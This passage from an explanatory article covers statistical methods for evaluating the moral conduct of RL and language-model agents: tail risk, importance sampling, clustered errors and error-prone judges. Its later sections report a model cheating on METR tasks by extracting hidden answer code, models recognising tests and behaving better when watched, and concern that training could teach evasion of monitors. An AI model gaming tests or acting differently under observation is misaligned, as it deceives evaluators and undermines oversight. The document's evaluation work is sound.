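which matches the reported value apart from rounding. With about 2.7 degrees of freedom, the p-value is roughly 0.015. The difference is significant at the 5% level, but it rests on three policies per method and wouldn't survive a Bonferroni correction for five comparisons.

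### Is the per-episode agent more ethical?

In 1,000 episodes, the per-episode agent would kill more than one creature in about 4 episodes and the Lagrangian agent in about 13, a gap of less than one percentage point. But the per-episode agent would kill at least one creature in 560 episodes, compared with 480 for the Lagrangian agent. Which agent looks better depends on how many episodes the measure includes. The table shows average kills per episode, calculated from the published shares.

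| Episodes included | Per-episode agent | Lagrangian agent |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1% | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Worst 10% | 1.04 | 1.14 |
| Worst 50% | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| All | 0.56 | 0.49 |

The per-episode agent kills fewer creatures in its worst episodes than the Lagrangian agent does, but more in total. With only three seeds, the difference in totals may be due to chance. If the difference is real, the Lagrangian agent is the better choice for someone who wants as few dead creatures as possible.

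The two agents also had different budgets. The per-episode agent could kill at most one creature in each episode, while the Lagrangian agent could average 0.5 kills per episode. Each approximately met its own budget. Singh and colleagues write that the Lagrangian agent "leaks past the same budget", but they never trained it to stay below two kills in each episode. An average of 0.5 allows two kills in up to 25% of episodes, and the agent killed more than one creature in only 1.3%.

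A strict enough limit on the average number of violations per episode also limits the share of bad episodes, because the probability of at least one violation can't exceed the expected number. An agent that averages at most 0.01 kills per episode must have no kills in at least 99% of episodes. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a cost function based on this relationship, but shows that the resulting constraint is stricter than necessary. An agent that kills five creatures in 0.5% of its episodes and none in the rest averages 0.025 kills, so it would fail the 0.01 limit even though 99.5% of its episodes are clean.

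Neither leading agent would satisfy someone who thinks that killing harmless creatures is simply wrong, since both kill them in about half of their episodes. A per-episode agent with no allowance made almost no kills, with a return of 30.9. But a fixed penalty that never ended the episode also reduced the share of episodes with a kill to 1%, with a return of 31.8. The more complicated utility is therefore mainly useful when some violations are tolerable but several in the same episode are not.

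Singh and colleagues also claim that shortening the tail doesn't reduce return. The per-episode agent lost 2.90 ± 1.06 points compared with the task-only agent, and the Lagrangian agent lost 2.72 ± 1.70. With such wide intervals, the study could easily miss a one-point loss, so it hasn't shown that the per-episode agent is non-inferior at a margin of one point or less.

Some evidence suggests that the per-episode training missed better policies. Raising the allowance from one kill to four lowered the mean return from 34.2 to 33.2, which Singh and colleagues attribute to the temptation being concentrated in the first kill. But with four kills allowed, the utility of nearly every episode is its return minus one point per kill, which is exactly what the weighted-sum agent with weight 0.1 maximises. That agent's utility is about 35.3 − 0.9 = 34.4, while the agent trained on this utility can't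 score more than 33.2, its mean return before kills are deducted. Chance differences between seeds could explain part of the gap. Discounting could too, because it stops the step-by-step rewards from adding up exactly to the utility, and the researchers estimate that it can shift returns by three to four points.

### The other two dilemmas

The gap between the methods looks much larger on Sustainability. At a return of about 34.5, the per-episode agent had a worst-decile mean of 1.14, compared with 3.73 for the nearest Lagrangian agent. The per-episode agent committed more than one violation in 10% of episodes, and the Lagrangian agent did so in 55%.

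If 10% of all the per-episode agent's episodes contained at least two violations, the worst tenth would average at least 2, not 1.14. The figures are compatible only if Singh and colleagues calculated a worst-decile mean for each seed and then averaged the three means. Even then, most of the bad episodes must come from a single training run, which would have exceeded its allowance in more than a fifth of its episodes. They do report that one Sustainability run collapsed.

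The Lagrangian figure is also hard to interpret. An agent with two or more violations in 55% of its episodes averages at least 1.1 violations per episode, so either its budget was two or four violations, or it exceeded a smaller one. A violation in Sustainability earned only about 1.1 points and carried a penalty of 1 for the per-episode agent, so that agent had little reason to use its allowance.

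Proportional Force couldn't separate the methods, because it gave agents little incentive to break the rule. The task-only agent made a forbidden long-range kill in only 14 of every million steps, or about once in 200 episodes. Every method therefore had almost no violations, and those low rates aren't evidence that any method works.

The dilemma exposed a weakness in a variant of the per-episode method. Singh and colleagues fitted a small neural network to preferences between recorded episodes instead of writing down the utility, and used their own rule to decide which episode was better. The recordings for Proportional Force included no episode with more than one violation, so the network had to extrapolate beyond that, and at high returns it scored episodes with three violations above episodes with one. Agents trained on it lost about 1.5 points of return without becoming safer.

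### When an average is enough

Singh and colleagues accept that the mean is the right target when violations in different episodes can offset each other, as with a budget for electricity or network bandwidth. If a robot uses too much power today, it can save the same amount tomorrow. They recommend the simpler Lagrangian method when only the long-run rate matters, and per-episode training when the limit must hold within each episode.

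Tetteh and Fleming's results suggest that evaluators should measure the tail in either case, but that training on it isn't always necessary or sufficient. On tasks where a simulated robot must move without exceeding a speed limit, some methods that control only the mean also kept the worst-decile mean within budget. For example, a Lagrangian method averaged 2.9 cost points on one such task, with a worst-decile mean of 6.1. Training with a stricter limit on the mean also produced safe tails in single-seed tests. On navigation tasks crowded with hazards, even methods designed to control the tail failed, and tightening their constraints destroyed the return before the tail became safe.

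### Searching for rare failures

Tail behavior is harder to measure than average behavior. Tetteh and Fleming ran 100 test episodes per policy, so each worst-decile mean averages only ten episodes. Suppose a policy commits ten violations in 2% of its episodes and none in the rest. In a 100-episode test, each bad episode adds 0.1 to the overall mean but 1 to the worst-decile mean. The standard error is 0.14 for the overall mean and 1.4 for the worst-decile mean, so estimating both with the same standard error takes 100 times as many episodes for the worst-decile mean.

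Random testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives the example of a policy for the four-legged robot Go2 that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000 attempts. On average, an evaluator would need about 2,800 attempts to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred.

Evaluators can instead look for situations in which the agent is likely to fail. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested this idea on a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, a typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so even 300,000 random test episodes would have had a 7% chance of including no falls.

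They trained a neural network to predict the probability of a fall from the starting posture, using data from earlier in training, when the agent fell more often. Their search then drew many postures at random, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. This typically took about 33 episodes. The method assumes that the finished agent fails in similar ways to its earlier, weaker versions. If training has replaced the old failures with new ones, the network may give the highest risk to the wrong postures.

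A search deliberately over-represents dangerous situations, so its raw failure rate is far too high. *Importance sampling* corrects this by weighting each failure by

W = (probability of the situation in normal use)/(probability of the situation in the test).

Suppose 1% of rooms have a cot in the doorway, and the robot wakes a baby in 20% of those rooms and never in the others. An evaluator runs 100 episodes in rooms with a blocked doorway and 100 in other rooms, and records 20 wakings. Blocked rooms make up 1% of normal use but 50% of the test, so each waking has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. The estimated rate is 20 × 0.02/200 = 0.2%, which matches the true rate, with a standard error of 0.04 percentage points. An evaluator who sampled rooms at random from normal use would need about 12,500 episodes for the same precision, and would have a 67% chance of finding no wakings in 200 episodes.

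With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it couldn't identify the most reliable of those. The search helped them pick a version that was more than three times as reliable.

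Importance sampling works badly if the search neglects situations in which the agent also fails. Suppose the evaluator had run 198 of the 200 episodes in rooms with a blocked doorway and only two in ordinary rooms. If the robot woke a baby in one of those two episodes, that episode would have a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and would raise the estimate by about 50 percentage points. If the robot sometimes wakes babies in ordinary rooms but happened not to in those two episodes, the estimate would miss that harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage.

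A common safeguard is to draw a fixed share of test episodes from normal conditions. If that share is 20%, no weight can exceed 1/0.2 = 5. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to put an upper bound on a control system's failure probability. The normal episodes can also reveal failures that the search missed.

Random testing and targeted search work best together, because the search finds dangerous failures that developers can fix, and the random episodes show how often the agent causes harm in normal use. If a search finds no failures, the evaluator can't apply the rule of three to its episodes, because the rule assumes a random sample of the situations the agent will meet.

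## What changes when the agent is a language model?

A language model is a program that learns to continue text. It becomes an agent when its output triggers actions, such as choosing an option in a text game or sending commands to other software. Many of the agents that researchers now test for moral conduct are language models, and developers often train them further with reinforcement learning.

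The evaluator can seldom repeat that training. A research team can train 30 milk robots, but hardly anyone can train 30 versions of a commercial language model. The evaluator usually has one finished model, so repeated episodes measure that model and not the method that trained it.

### Harm in text games

In 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Labels record the points on offer and three kinds of harm: ethical violations such as deception or killing, gains in power, and losses to other characters' well-being. The evaluator adds up each kind of harm over a playthrough and expresses the total as a percentage of a random agent's average over 1,000 playthroughs. A score of 162 means 62% more harm than random play.

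Pan and colleagues found that agents trained only for points behaved in power-seeking ways. They proposed an "artificial conscience", which lowers the estimated value of harmful options during training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, tried to correct agents after training instead. They trained classifiers to predict whether an option involves a given harm, and mixed the classifiers' preferences with those of a task-only agent:

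π(a) = (1 − α) × P_task(a) + α × P_classifier(a),

where each P is a probability of choosing option a. At α = 0 the agent plays for points alone, and at α = 1 it follows only the classifier.

| Agent | Points (% of those available) | Ethical violations (random = 100) | Power (random = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Task-only | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
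| Classifier mixed in, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| LLaMA 2 | 12.8 | 104 | 101 |
| LLaMA 2 with an ethical instruction | 12.4 | 97 | 99 |

Mujtaba and colleagues emphasise that mixing in the classifier at α = 0.5 cut violations by 62 points. But it also reduced the agent's game points by almost half. The artificial conscience cut violations by 56 points while reducing game points by only 7%, so many users would prefer it.

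Both versions of LLaMA 2, a small language model from 2023, earned about as many points as the random agent and did about as much harm. They may simply have played badly, so their results are weak evidence of moral restraint. The results also don't show how current models would behave. The task-only agent's harm score may be high partly because it survived longer.

The study used ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, chosen because they covered the most kinds of harm, and ten playthroughs per agent. The published violation score for α = 0.5 is 100.1 ± 4.0, where 4.0 is the standard deviation across agents that Mujtaba and colleagues steered away from different harms, such as killing or deception. It is not a confidence interval, so readers can't tell whether the difference between 100 and 106 exceeds sampling error.

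Steering an agent away from one harm can also increase another. Mujtaba and colleagues found negative correlations between killing and deception, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in the games. An evaluator who reported only killings would miss the increase in deception.

### Moral rewards in the prisoner's dilemma

Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, trained a language model, Gemma2-2b-it, directly on moral rewards. The model played the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets nothing. In a single round, a player scores more by defecting whatever the other does, but two cooperators do better than two defectors.

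A "deontological" version of the model lost 3 points whenever it defected against an opponent who had just cooperated, and it learned to almost never do so. A "utilitarian" version, rewarded with the sum of both players' points, learned to cooperate. In tests on four other two-player games, the utilitarian version still cooperated almost every time, even in a game where the highest joint total sometimes required defection.

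The utilitarian model also did as well on the deontological rule as the model trained on that rule. An agent that always cooperates can't break a rule about when to defect, so a perfect score doesn't show that it has learned the rule. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games were too similar to the training game to show that the moral training generalises.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) makes the moral conflict more explicit by adding a moral context to the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a shared pot. The language models playing these games often failed to act on that context, particularly when doing so meant losing points.

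Tennant and colleagues could repeat the training, which most evaluators of language models cannot do. They trained each version from five random seeds, for 1,000 episodes each. They tested every trained model on each game in ten episodes of five moves, so each average in their main test covers 250 moves by five models.

Their figure shows 95% confidence intervals, but it's unclear from the caption whether the sample size is the number of moves or the number of models. For a claim about the training method, it should be the number of models, which is five. Even if none of the five had broken the rule, the 95% upper bound on the share of training runs that produce a rule-breaking model would be 45%. All five also started from the same copy of Gemma, so they aren't fully independent.

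### What has to vary between episodes

A claim about a language model's conduct usually covers many situations, many ways of phrasing a request and many random outputs. An evaluator who varies only one of these can run thousands of episodes and still learn little about the other two.

Outputs vary because the model normally draws each *token*, a word or part of a word, at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature zero the model should always choose the most probable token, but small rounding differences in the hardware can still change the choice.

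Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured the effect of randomness in 60,000 attempts at software-repair tasks. They ran each combination of model, software and temperature ten times on the same 500 tasks. The best and worst of the ten success rates differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination, and temperature zero didn't remove the variation. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The two attempts then searched different parts of the code, and only one repaired the fault.

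Lowering the temperature can also hide misconduct. Suppose a model answers a question truthfully with probability 0.7 and lies with probability 0.3. At temperature zero it would practically always choose the truthful answer, so the test would find no lies, although customers using the normal setting would be lied to about three times in ten. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) therefore advises evaluators not to change the temperature just to reduce variance.

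A language model's choices can also depend on how the actions are labelled. Tennant and colleagues called the two moves "action1" and "action2" during training. New labels at test time made little difference, but swapping the meanings of the original labels changed the model's behaviour. The model had partly learned to prefer a label, which a test with only the original wording would have missed.

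In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with five repetitions and five paraphrases of each task. Most models handled simulated technical faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded. An evaluator who uses only one wording, even for 1,000 runs, can't measure how much the results depend on that wording.

Repeating one scenario many times can't show how agents do on others. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran a single coding task 52 times for each pairing it tested, so its results show in detail how outcomes vary on that task only. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that the ranking of agents can change with the sample of tasks and the mix of difficulty.

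### Repeated attempts at one scenario

Attempts at the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. One agent tested by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks per attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard, the last two figures would have been 1 − 0.656^5 = 88% and 0.344^5 = 0.5%. The agent must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and others almost never.

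For moral conduct, the corresponding figures are the share of scenarios in which the agent behaves well at least once and the share in which it does so every time. The second matters more to someone who will use the agent daily. The two can differ widely. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent passed 24 of 87 tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time. An agent's overall score can be stable even when its results on individual items vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, and the agent's overall quality score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale, but on 16 of the 32 test items it passed in some runs and failed in others.

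Attempts at one scenario form a *cluster*, like milk-robot episodes that share a room layout, and the ordinary standard error is too small. Miller gives the clustered version as

clustered SE = √( SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄) ),

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of attempts, s_ic is the score of attempt i at scenario c, and s̄ is the overall average. The sum covers every pair of attempts at the same scenario. A pair adds to it when both scores lie on the same side of the average.

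Suppose a model faces ten dilemmas ten times each. It lies in every attempt at two of them and never in the other eight, so its violation rate is 20%. The ordinary standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04. The clustered standard error also includes a term for each ordered pair of different attempts at the same dilemma. Each dilemma has 90 such pairs, which contribute 0.8² = 0.64 each in the two dilemmas where the model lies and 0.2² = 0.04 each in the other eight. The total is 144, so the clustered standard error is √(0.0016 + 144/10,000) = 0.126, about three times as large. Because repeating a dilemma never changed the result, the 100 attempts give no more information about the violation rate than one attempt at each dilemma would.

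Gaps of this size can occur in real tests. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on another reading test. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the ratio for each test.

Planning requires a simpler formula. If every scenario gets m attempts, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by the *design effect*,

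1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between scenarios. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* reports ρ = 0.78. With five attempts per task, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.78 = 4.1, so 435 attempts at 87 tasks are worth about 106 attempts at separate tasks. An evaluator who wants a precise average should therefore spend most of the budget on new scenarios. A few repetitions of each are still necessary to find out whether the model behaves consistently.

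A reworded scenario isn't necessarily a new one. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 school mathematics problems produced from templates. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, but 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten problems each. Scores could likewise vary more on a moral test of ten trolley dilemmas that differ only in names than on a test of ten distinct dilemmas.

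### When there are only a few scenarios

Clustered standard errors need many clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with known true scores and found that both ordinary and clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples. Even with 100 independent questions, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for independent questions, and a Bayesian model that gives each cluster its own success rate for clustered questions.

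Bowyer and colleagues' main simulation favored that model because the data followed its assumptions. When they tested other assumptions, the Bayesian methods generally did no worse than the normal formula. Miller considers the normal formula adequate for large tests, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. A moral test with 10 or 20 dilemmas is clearly small enough for Bowyer and colleagues' concerns to apply.

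Qiu's results support them. With ten templates, ordinary 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time, and resampling whole templates raised this to 85%. Qiu got closer to 95% by estimating ρ from a separate set of problems and multiplying the width of the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. Evaluators of moral conduct could use a ρ estimated from an earlier test, as long as its scenarios varied in the same way.

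When a model commits no violations, the clustered standard error is zero. Suppose a model commits none in ten attempts at each of ten dilemmas. If all 100 attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate would be 3%. If attempts at the same dilemma always turn out alike, the evaluator effectively has ten observations and the bound is 26%. The correct bound is probably somewhere in between, but the evaluator can't tell where from a test with no violations.

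### When cheating decides the task score

So far, the primary goal and the moral sub-goals have had separate scores. The two are harder to separate when an agent succeeds at the task by breaking the rules. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a human takes to do the software tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software, and the model's estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the attempts that involved cheating.

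| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

A language model's measured success rate can depend heavily on how the evaluator scores tasks where the model cheated. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 20 without cheating, and cheats on the other 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 71% (50/70) if the evaluator discards those tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Each figure could have a narrow confidence interval that excludes the other two, because the interval reflects sampling error and not the choice of scoring rule.

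Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, measures what the model achieves within the rules. It may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the model gets past the automatic checks, which is a poor measure of skill. Discarding these attempts can bias the estimate, because models may cheat more on tasks they find difficult. It also left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

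METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on the cheating detector, because an undetected cheat counts as a success.

Evaluators of ethical agents have to make the same choice. If the milk robot reaches its goal by crossing a sleeping baby's cell, they can record either a successful delivery with one violation or a failed delivery. Separate scores for delivery and violations show both facts. If evaluators must use a single score, they should decide how to count misconduct before the test and show how the result changes under the alternatives.

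### Judges that make mistakes

In a grid world, a detector can check whether the robot's position matches a baby's. Deciding whether a conversation was deceptive is harder, and evaluators often use another language model as the judge. Rabanser and colleagues used one to find violations and grade their severity, and they acknowledge that it has reliability problems of its own.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score so that good results elsewhere can't hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the violation rate times the average severity of violations, where a minor violation counts as 0.25 and a grave one as 1. An agent with minor violations in 4% of tasks and an agent with grave violations in 1% both score 0.99, so readers still need the rate and the severity separately.

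False alarms matter most when violations are rare. If a judge recognises a share h of real violations and wrongly flags a share f of clean episodes, the measured rate is

measured rate = h × r + f × (1 − r),

where r is the true violation rate. Suppose h is 90% and f is 5%. A model that violates a rule in 2% of episodes gets a measured rate of 6.7%, and one that does so in 4% gets 8.4%. The second model is twice as bad but looks only a quarter worse. Running a million more episodes would give very precise estimates of 6.7% and 8.4%.

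The evaluator can correct the rate if people check a random sample of the judge's decisions, including those on episodes it marked as clean. Solving the formula for r gives (measured rate − f)/(h − f). But the correction is sensitive to errors in f. If the evaluator believes that f is 6% when it is really 5%, the first model's estimated rate falls from 2% to 0.8%. The human-checked sample therefore has to be large, and the final interval has to include its uncertainty.

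In *AgentLens*, most of the variation between runs came from whether the agent completed the task, not from the judge's scores. This is evidence that the judge is consistent, but it could still be consistently wrong. Only comparing its verdicts with correct answers can show whether it is accurate.

A benchmark's reference answers may be wrong. An earlier audit of τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out, nearly every model's measured safety improved, so some of the apparent misconduct may have come from faulty tasks.

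### Models that recognise a test

A language model may also notice that it is being tested and behave better than usual. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation, but this doesn't prove that the model changed its conduct to look good. The model cheated fairly openly, and METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was easy to see.

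A language model that recognises when it is being tested can make its measured violation rate too low. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of ordinary episodes, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Its expected measured rate is 0.2 × 5% = 1%, however many tests the evaluator runs. After 1,000 clean tests, the usual 95% upper bound would be 0.3%. If the evaluator knew that the model had recognised 80% of them, the bound on its rate in unrecognised episodes would be 1.5%. In practice no one knows this share, so the test gives no reliable bound on conduct in normal use.

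Falling violation rates are therefore ambiguous. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. Evaluators can make test scenarios more realistic and compare the results with records of real use. METR says OpenAI's monitoring of how its own staff used the model revealed relevant incidents. But METR says evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to check whether training is merely teaching models to avoid the monitors, which a traditional pre-release test doesn't provide.
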